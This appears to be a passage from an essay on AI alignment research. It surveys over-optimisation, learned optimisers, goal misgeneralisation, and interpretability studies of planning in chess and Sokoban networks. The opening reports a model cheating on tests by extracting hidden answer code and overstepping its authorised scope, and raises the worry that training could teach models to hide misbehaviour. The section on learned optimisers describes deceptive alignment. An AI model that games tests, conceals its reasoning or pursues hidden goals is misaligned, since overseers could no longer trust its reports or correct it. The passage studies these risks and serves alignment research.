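In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats. The results show that a developer who selected models by raw test score would have rewarded cheating, but they don't directly measure over-optimisation in training.

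METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected incidents and shared them. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's text, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.) METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning for a similar reason. If training rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the reasoning would become a worse guide to what the model was about to do. OpenAI is making practical use of the effect that Gao and colleagues measured, by not optimising the reasoning at all.

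In other events of 2026, capable systems also overstepped limits that their developers thought they had set. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents under test can harm outsiders. In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Testing revealed the problem before release, but years of experience with human feedback had not been enough to produce a model that reliably stayed within its instructions.

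AI systems have also begun to do some of this work. Anthropic says its automated researchers, AI agents that carry out alignment research, mitigated all ten of the alignment failures it gave them. If such results hold up elsewhere, practical work could speed up a great deal and would need few new concepts. However, people can assign only failures they have already noticed, and they need a measure of whether a fix has worked. An automated researcher that tries thousands of fixes is itself optimising that measure, so it could find one that improves the score without correcting the fault. Developers can check for this by keeping some tests out of the research process.

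### What each side can claim

People who favour going ahead can claim that researchers found the method's weakness by using it. Christiano and colleagues saw a small version of it in Pong in 2017, Gao and colleagues had measured it by 2022, and later researchers proposed several ways to reduce it. Aouad and colleagues developed a theory that answers a question left open by those measurements, and it would have been hard to ask for such a theory in 2015. Limiting how far the model drifts during training also gives developers an easy partial substitute for the exact concepts that Wentworth wants, since the proxy only has to be good near the starting model.

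Theorists can claim that they described the danger first and that Taylor's cap gives a guarantee the usual penalty lacks. Developers were relying on that penalty before anyone had proved that it could fail with heavy-tailed errors. Nearly all the evidence also comes from failures that did little harm, such as endless rallies and padded answers, so we can infer little from it about a system that can manipulate its reward model.

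This record is strong evidence that useful alignment work doesn't have to wait for a theory of agents, but much weaker evidence that the same approach will be enough for more powerful systems. Limiting drift works by keeping a system close to behaviour that people already understand, and companies want systems that go well beyond that behaviour.

OpenAI has said that safety cases should precede frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers can't test the finished model before training starts, so they have to argue from smaller models, planned safeguards, and an account of what training will produce. They need reasons to expect that trends in smaller models will continue, but they don't need a complete theory of agents. The curves for best-of-n passed one test of extrapolation, from a thousand answers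 to 60,000. Nobody has a comparable prediction for how often a larger model will exceed its authorised scope.

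## Learned optimisers: looking for goals and search inside trained networks

Developers choose how to score a network during training, but they don't choose how it earns a high score. The network may learn habits that happen to score well. It may also learn to work out which actions would achieve some goal, which may not be the one the developers had in mind.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set out the standard version of this worry. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that make the network score well. The resulting network usually isn't one. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors because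 training searched for weights that produce few errors, but it doesn't do any searching itself. Training might, however, find a network that compares plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, or more plainly, a learned optimiser.

The *base objective* is what training rewards, and the *mesa-objective* is what the learned optimiser searches for. Programmers write only the base objective. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching the door in each of 1,000 mazes, and every door is red. An agent that wants doors and an agent that wants red things will get the same score. If the next mazes have blue doors and red furniture, the agent that wants red things will still find its way around them skilfully, but it will walk past the door.

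The reward in this example is exactly right, unlike the learned reward models that policies over-optimise. The worry is also more specific than Taylor's argument about reasoning in subsystems, because it concerns a particular computation that researchers can look for. Hubinger and colleagues also raise the possibility of *deceptive alignment*, in which a learned optimiser understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to its own goal. Such an agent would also score 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues don't claim to know how likely any of this is, and they write that the conditions that produce learned optimisers are very poorly understood.

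### A ball, a thermostat and four definitions

Anyone looking for a learned optimiser has to decide what counts as one. A ball in a bowl and a thermostat are useful test cases because both reliably bring about a certain state, yet few people think either wants anything.

If an optimiser has to search internally, neither the thermostat nor the ball qualifies. The thermostat compares a reading with a setting and flips a switch, and the ball just rolls. But this definition also leaves out anything that steers well without searching. A table listing the best move in every chess position would never lose a winnable game, yet it wouldn't search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

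In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimising system by its behaviour, without reference to its internals, as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations", even if disturbed along the way. A thermostat qualifies, together with its heater and room. So does a ball in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any starting point and rolls back if pushed. Most people would say the ball shouldn't count. The definition also excludes a chess program that calculates very well but isn't connected to a board, because nothing in the world moves towards a target. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it doesn't separate the agent from its environment.

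"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right but slips the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 by going right and 0.3 by going left. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left, whereas a ball would not adapt to such a change.

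The thermostat fails this test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch it on when the room is cold and make the room colder. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy, because its weights no longer change. A policy with fixed weights could still search through plans for a bad goal, so this test may exclude some of the learned optimisers that people worry about. A language model is harder to classify, because it can change its answer after reading that the heater is now a cooler.

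MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. The score is the average of

log (probability given the goal) − log (probability at random),

where the prediction allows for some level of incompetence and uses whichever level fits best. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. (A mouse that always runs away from it scores 0.69 too, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.)

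A thermostat that always switches correctly would also score 0.69 for keeping the room at its setting. The ball would get the same score if someone treated its direction of roll as a decision. The measure therefore includes anything whose behaviour a goal predicts well, whether or not the goal explains that behaviour. It can also miss a goal-directed system if nobody tests the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can always get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us very little.

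| Definition | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Trained network with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches internally for a high score (Hubinger and colleagues) | No | No | Depends on what it computes |
| Moves robustly towards a target (Flint) | Yes | Yes, with its heater and room | Depends on what disturbances it can handle |
| Would adapt if its actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Only with its designers | Generally only with its training process |
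| A goal predicts its choices (MacDermott and colleagues) | Yes, if rolling is a decision | Yes | Depends on the goal one tests |

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of this kind can be objective. One of its objections is that a mouse in a grid without cheese does as well as it can, whatever it does. This objection is weak, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. A better objection is that it's hard to tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin, and someone has to decide which goals to compare. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that two mice watching each other have to reason about each other's reasoning, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Still, a measure that depends on the choice of goal can be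 useful to someone testing for a particular goal, such as a developer who suspects that a model is trying to block access to its own weights.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers could look for the failure itself before settling on a definition. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was placed randomly. The agents could still get past enemies and obstacles, but they tended to miss the coin and run to the end of the level.

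Rohin Shah and co-authors repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and defined the failure in general terms. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues an undesired goal that worked well in training but works badly in a new situation. The definition excludes an agent that falls into the first pit on every new level, because that agent has lost its abilities. The CoinRun agents kept theirs and used them to pursue the wrong goal.

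The definition requires only that some goal fits the agent's behaviour. The CoinRun agents may search through plans for reaching the right-hand wall, or they may have learned a habit of going right and jumping over obstacles. The experiment doesn't show which. It confirms part of what Hubinger and colleagues predicted, that abilities can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal doesn't, but it provides no evidence of a learned optimiser.

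It also led to practical advice. Langosco and his co-authors found that agents missed the coin less often if more of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah's version, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that trained only on the original levels but kept learning in the changed ones without any reward. Varying the training levels works well when a developer already suspects that an agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level, but nobody has a list of everything a language model might confuse.

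### Looking ahead in chess

Some researchers have looked directly for search inside networks that play games. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, in which a network guides a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network processes each position once and outputs a probability for each move, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

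They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook's move before it plays the knight's. The researchers tested this in three ways:

- *Swapping activity.* They took the network's internal activity for one square and replaced it with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares, leaving out the altered one and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.
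- *Cutting a connection.* One component of the network often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.
- *Reading the plan.* A simple classifier could read off the square of the third move with 92% accuracy. On a copy of the network with random weights, it managed 15%.

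Together these are strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, and did not test whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several lines. They also chose puzzles where looking ahead was especially likely to matter, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead.

The network sometimes finds the right move but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They found 8,648 hard puzzles where a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it, often with a quieter one. Many of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and nearly half ended in checkmate. The tests from 2024 showed that the look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles.

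The researchers suspected that the late layers had learned a preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The final layer also makes the network far stronger in ordinary games, with a rating of about 2270 compared with 1670 for the layer before it, so the preference for safety is not simply a defect.

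This complicates the picture of a learned optimiser, in which one objective guides the search and the search determines what the system does. In Leela, other heuristics sometimes override the result of looking ahead. A developer who finds a search process inside a network therefore can't assume that it controls the network's behaviour, or infer from a wrong answer that the network hadn't found the right one.

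### Plans for pushing boxes

The best evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning procedure. Under their working definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They used this definition to decide which three things to look for.

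Simple classifiers trained on the network's activity for each square predicted whether the agent would later step onto that square and whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a route turned out not to work, the network often replaced it with a longer one. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave it time to improve its plan.

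The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with the result for random patterns in brackets.

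| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Agent pushes the box the long way | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reverse-engineered a network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without a classifier. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each represent a direction. Activity in a channel at a given square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. Connections within the network extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases it. If the network represents two alternative routes for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

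Wiping the memory of the 59 path channels at each step lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers, the researchers also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which still lowered the share by 41.3%. They understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by strengthening the connections that extend routes.

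Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers that act as agents exist. In the network they studied, there is also a small gap between the base objective and what the network computes. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the activity in the path channels doesn't represent how long a route is. The network usually picks shorter routes only because they connect to the target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

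Their claim is convincing about search, because the network builds competing routes and chooses between them. It's less clear that the network has an explicitly represented objective, as Hubinger and colleagues require. The path activity works partly like a measure of value, but part of the preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow and isn't stored as a value. This gap is harmless here, but researchers study it because, as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) explains, understanding how a network plans and represents its objective could help people detect or correct a wrong goal. So far this has worked only for small networks in games where the researchers knew what a plan would look like.

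### Do large models have coherent preferences?

Nobody can yet take apart a leading language model in this way, so researchers test whether its answers look like those of an agent with a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors asked models to choose between hundreds of outcomes, two at a time. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that a model prefers A to B with probability

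Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. If A averages 1, B averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time. Some patterns of choice can't fit. A model that chose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time, would need A to have a higher average than itself.

Larger models fitted the formula better and had such circular preferences less often. They also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. Nobody would have chosen some of the models' preferences, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

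Critics object that the questions force a choice. A model that would otherwise say two lives count equally must name one, and a slight leaning in its wording can look like a value. Asking each question with the options in both orders helps, but it makes a model that always picks the first answer look indifferent. Forced choices also can't distinguish indifference from the preferential gaps that Thornley wants agents to have. So the results support the claim that larger models answer such questions more consistently. They are weaker evidence that a model has stable preferences when it can answer freely, and weaker still that it would act on them.

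Even perfect coherence wouldn't settle whether a model pursues goals, as Rohin Shah argued in the 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. A robot that only twitches maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the complete history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches, and 0 to every other history. Any behaviour can be described this way, so calling something a utility maximiser doesn't imply that it will gather resources or resist shutdown. That conclusion requires a further assumption about what the utility function covers, for instance that it depends only on a few features of the final outcome.

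*Utility Engineering* restricts the outcomes to a fixed list, so its results aren't trivial in the way the twitching robot is. The models could have failed the test, and smaller ones did worse. But Shah's argument still shows that we can't infer from coherent answers that a model tries to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. A historian could rank a hundred possible endings to a war consistently without trying to cause any of them.

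*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and co-authors, points the other way. They ran models many times on the same problems and divided the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error that remains when one averages all the attempts, and *variance* is how much the attempts differ from each other. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

variance / (bias² + variance).

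Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that answers 3 and 5 on two attempts has an average of 4, so its squared bias is 16, its variance is 1 and its incoherence is 1/17, or about 6%. A model that answers −3 and 5 has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is about 94%. The total error is 17 in both cases, but only the model that answers 3 and 5 is wrong in a consistent direction.

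Hägele and his co-authors found that models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned and acted. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but often equally or less coherent on the hardest tasks. The researchers suggest that capable AI's failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, total error drops from 20 to 4, but incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. Erratic mistakes are also compatible with a steady goal. A chess player who always wants to win will lose difficult games in many different ways. The results are good evidence that long, hard tasks produce unpredictable failures, which developers have to guard against whatever the cause. They are much weaker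 evidence about what a model would aim at if it were competent enough to succeed.

Both studies' findings can therefore be true of the same model. It could give consistent answers to short questions about its preferences and still act incoherently during a task that takes hours.

### What a capable agent must know

Jonathan Richens and co-authors proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals can recover this model from the agent's choices, even if the model is not a separate part of the agent.

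Their method works roughly like this. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and we want to know how often the agent expects it to. We let the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls. One is for the door to open at most k times, and the other is for it to open more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches goals when k is about 30, we can infer that it expects the lever to work about 30% of the time. The estimate is more accurate when the agent can achieve goals that take more steps and when it fails less often. An agent that only has to achieve goals one step away needn't have such a model.

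This result gives the theorists some support. It applies to agents of any architecture, and it means that a system can't become competent at long and varied tasks through habits that carry no information about consequences. But it assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely and performs reasonably well on every goal in a large set. A developer would have to check how closely a real model meets those conditions.

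The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent has a goal of its own. The experimenter supplies the goals, which lets her infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. If she doesn't know what the agent wants, very different goals can fit the same behaviour, as with the dieter and the cake.
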